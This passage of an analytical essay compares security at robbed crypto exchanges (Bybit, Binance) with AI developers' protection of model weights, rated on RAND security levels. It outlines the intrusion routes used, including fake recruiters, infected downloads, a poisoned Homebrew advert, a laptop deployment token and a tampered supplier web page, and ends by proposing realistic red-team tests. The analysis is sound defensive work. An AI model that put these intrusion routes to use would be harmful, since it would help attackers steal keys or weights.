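North Korea can certainly run OC4 operations, the class that involves about 100 people and a state's resources. RAND cites an allegation that the country spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. But investigators described fake recruiters, infected downloads and stolen credentials, which ten experienced professionals could manage in the five months that the Binance campaign took, and that puts the methods at OC3. Binance's phrase "zero-day malware" makes the attack sound more advanced. "Zero-day" normally refers to a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, whereas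 the malicious code in the assignment ran because an engineer set the assignment up.

If these were OC3 operations, both exchanges were probably below SL3 along the paths the attackers took, since a system at SL3 should be likely to stop such an operation. If they were OC4 operations, even an exchange at SL3 could have been robbed. The security levels assigned below assume OC3 operations.

| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
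| --- | --- | --- |
| Key storage | About SL3, but untested in the theft | About SL3, if no key leaked |
| Approval or signing requests | SL1 or SL2 | SL1 or SL2 |
| Engineers' devices | Too little evidence | About SL2 |
| Suppliers | SL1 or SL2 | Too little evidence |

Both exchanges stored their keys in line with the main idea of SL3, that people can use the secret without being able to copy it. Bybit's signers used hardware wallets, and Binance divided its key among several machines. Rating either exchange at SL3 is still generous, because neither has shown that it met the other requirements, such as tests by an elite outside team.

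The systems for using the keys were weaker. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, but Bybit's signers all relied on one web page. The main theme of SL3 is reducing the attack surface (the number of places to attack), and Rivas and colleagues write that Safe's wallet had a much larger one than Bybit needed. A contract that could only make ordinary transfers would have had no delegate call for the attackers to misuse. At Binance, a token on one engineer's laptop was enough for the attackers to place their code among the wallet systems.

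Binance's prompt response to the June infection is the best evidence that its engineers' devices met SL2, which includes rapid incident response. Under SL3, defenders also assume that an attacker may already have unexpected access, so a powerful token shouldn't be on a laptop at all. Investigators found no break-in at Bybit, so the theft shows little about Bybit's own devices.

The Wilson Center describes the Bybit theft as a supply chain compromise. SL2 requires a security review of each supplier, and SL3 requires suppliers that can reach sensitive material to be as secure as the firm itself. Bybit may have reviewed Safe, but it relied on Safe even though one Safe engineer's session was enough to change the live website. Binance's altered copy of Homebrew came from a malicious advert, not from Homebrew's makers, so it doesn't show how carefully Binance checked its suppliers.

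If Thiergart's estimate from May 2025 was right, security at most frontier AI developers was then about as strong as on Binance's engineers' devices and somewhat weaker than in either exchange's key storage. The developers may have since caught up with the exchanges on storage.

### Why a single score would mislead

Bybit guarded its keys well, but a supplier could change what its signers saw. Averaging its levels would give about SL2, which wrongly suggests ordinary good practice throughout. Reporting only the lowest level would correctly show that a thief had an easy route, but Bybit's managers would still not know whether to spend money on better storage or a better approval procedure.

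The risk implied by a security score also depends on the secret being protected. An exchange could lack SL3's egress limit without being easier to rob, and a developer with a system like Binance's signing service would be in much less danger than Binance was.

Even one AI developer may need more than one score, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and training techniques.

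### Three views of which industry is ahead

Some people would say custodians are better protected because they isolate their keys and face constant attack. Most of a custodian's coins can stay offline, and its staff can practise key ceremonies and restore backups for years before an emergency. Thefts are also public, so when one exchange loses money, its competitors learn of it within hours and have a strong reason to respond. AsiaOne's *Crypto exchanges call for quick moves to bolster defences after Binance heist* (2026) reported little more than a day after the theft that Coinbase had adjusted the systems that store its keys offline, "solely out of an abundance of caution". An AI developer rarely gets such a warning, because a rival that loses its weights may never find out or may keep quiet.

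This is good evidence that custodians have had more chances to learn, but weaker evidence that they have learned enough, since Binance had about as much practice as any firm and still lost $6.3 billion. Firms also learn from practice mainly about the attacks they notice.

Others would say AI developers are better protected, because they can draw on the security teams of the biggest technology companies and because weights are hard to move. Google develops frontier models on its own infrastructure, and other developers rent computers from cloud companies that employ far more security staff than most exchanges could. RAND notes that organisations get various protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers.

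But a good cloud provider can't protect a customer from someone using the valid credentials of the customer's own engineer. Attackers got into Safe's Amazon cloud account without breaking into Amazon. RAND also names Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The size of the weights is the stronger argument, because it helps even after an intruder gets in. It helps much less if the developer sets its egress limit too high or an insider can carry a drive out.

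A third view is that outsiders cannot rank the two industries because neither publishes enough. Jonathan Riss of the security firm CertiK says outsiders cannot even compare exchanges with each other, though exchanges hold the same kind of secret and use similar methods. When Thiergart estimated developers' security levels, she said that such information was "of course not publicly stated anywhere". Binance has not released the limits that its signing service enforced, and Anthropic has not released the size of its egress limit, which would be two of the most useful facts for the comparison.

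This third view is the most convincing answer about whole industries, but it would go too far if it ruled out comparing individual controls. Outsiders can make some of these comparisons without seeing either firm's secret documents. For example, a key in a vault is harder to copy over a network than weights in the memory of a server that is handling customer requests.

### No known theft of a leading developer's weights

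No leading developer is publicly known to have had the weights of a closed frontier model stolen. The leaks that RAND counted involved models that the developers had already shared with outsiders. Meta's model appeared online after the company shared it with researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the other. Both leaks became public because somebody posted the weights, which a government that stole a model for its own use would have no reason to do.

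Silence is some evidence of security, but less than it seems. Suppose that before hearing any news, an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen a certain developer's weights, and that such a theft would stay secret 70% of the time. Hearing of no theft then lowers the estimate from 20% to about 15%:

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.149.

For an exchange, where perhaps 1% of large thefts would stay secret, the same lack of reports lowers the estimated chance of a large theft from 20% to about 0.25%. These numbers are invented, but the industries do differ, because coins leave a public record when they move.

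Even a firm that really has lost nothing may not be well protected. By 28 October 2026, attackers had been on the computers of two Binance wallet engineers for eight days. Someone could still have argued that day that Binance's security was good, because the last big theft from the exchange's own wallets was in 2019, when hackers took about $40 million in bitcoin.

Attackers may also have tried less hard to steal weights than coins. North Korean groups can spend stolen coins, but they would need expensive chips to use a frontier model and a willing buyer to sell one. If few capable groups have seriously tried to steal weights, an absence of thefts is weak evidence of how well developers would withstand a serious attempt. Attackers could quickly start trying harder as models become more valuable.

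### Coinbase in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

Starting in December 2024, criminals bribed some of Coinbase's overseas support staff to copy customer records. The staff had no access to passwords or private keys, but the records covered 69,461 customers and included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. In May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

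The other intrusion was Cathedral's, which by Anthropic's account did not reach model weights.

| | Coinbase | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Way in | Bribed support staff | Flaws in suppliers' software |
| Data reached | Customers' identities and balances | Internal messages, salaries and sales data |
| Duration | Months | Less than 12 hours |
| What the firm noticed by itself | Some of the staff's improper access | Part of the agents' activity |
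| Main secret | No access to private keys | No access to weights |

The intrusions are fairly good evidence that both firms separate ordinary business systems from their main secret, the keys or the model. Many firms fail to do this, although a support worker or a flaw in sales software should never give an attacker direct access to either. Neither case shows how strong the barrier is, because the criminals wanted customer records and got them, and it is unclear how hard Cathedral's agents tried to go further.

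The shorter intrusion at Anthropic doesn't prove that Anthropic detects intruders faster than Coinbase does. Cathedral reported its own work, while the criminals at Coinbase had reason to stay hidden. Coinbase's staff were also allowed to look up customers, so their searches could look like normal work.

Coinbase's data was more immediately useful to thieves than Anthropic's. Someone who knows a customer's name, telephone number and balance can pretend to be Coinbase and persuade the customer to send coins, without needing the exchange's keys. Anthropic's salary records don't provide a similarly direct way to get its weights, though they could help someone choose an employee to bribe. ASL-3 should stop the equivalent of Coinbase's support staff from taking a model, but Anthropic doesn't claim it would stop a bribed engineer with access to the systems that process weights.

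### Robbed exchanges are not typical custodians

Comparing Bybit and Binance with AI developers involves a selection problem, because thieves chose these two exchanges and succeeded in robbing them. Exchanges with weak controls are more likely to be robbed, so the victims are likely to have worse security than the industry as a whole. For example, a specialist custodian that processes withdrawals slowly may have nothing like Binance's automatic signing service.

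Looking only at robbed exchanges can also overstate how well exchanges are protected, because attackers will spend five months on the world's largest exchange but may not bother with a small one whose controls are much worse. Some exchanges that nobody has robbed are therefore safer than Binance, and others are just less attractive targets. The average exchange could be better or worse protected than the robbed ones.

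Investigators called in after a theft also find faults that existed before it. Before October 2026, few outsiders could have known that a Binance engineer's laptop held a token for deploying containers. A similar investigation at an AI developer might find similar tokens, old exceptions to its rules or a forgotten copy of a model. Comparing investigators' findings at an exchange with an AI developer's own security page is therefore unfair to the exchange.

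A better comparison would choose firms from both industries before anyone knew which had suffered losses, have the same team test each firm's security with the same access and budget, and record how far the testers got. Nobody has published one. Coinbase's bribery case and Cathedral's intrusion are a fairer pair than Binance and Anthropic, because neither Coinbase nor Cathedral lost its main secret, but two cases are too few to represent their industries.

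If custodians are better protected than AI developers, the crypto thefts are a serious warning about the risk to weights, because groups that can rob custodians should find developers easier to enter. If developers are better protected, the frequency of crypto thefts overstates that risk, though the same tricks may still get an intruder onto an engineer's computer. If the ranking is unknown, the thefts can't be used to estimate the probability that someone will steal a model, but developers can still use them to design realistic tests. For example, a developer could give its testers a deployment token like Engineer A's and control of two engineers' laptops, and see whether they can reach the weights.
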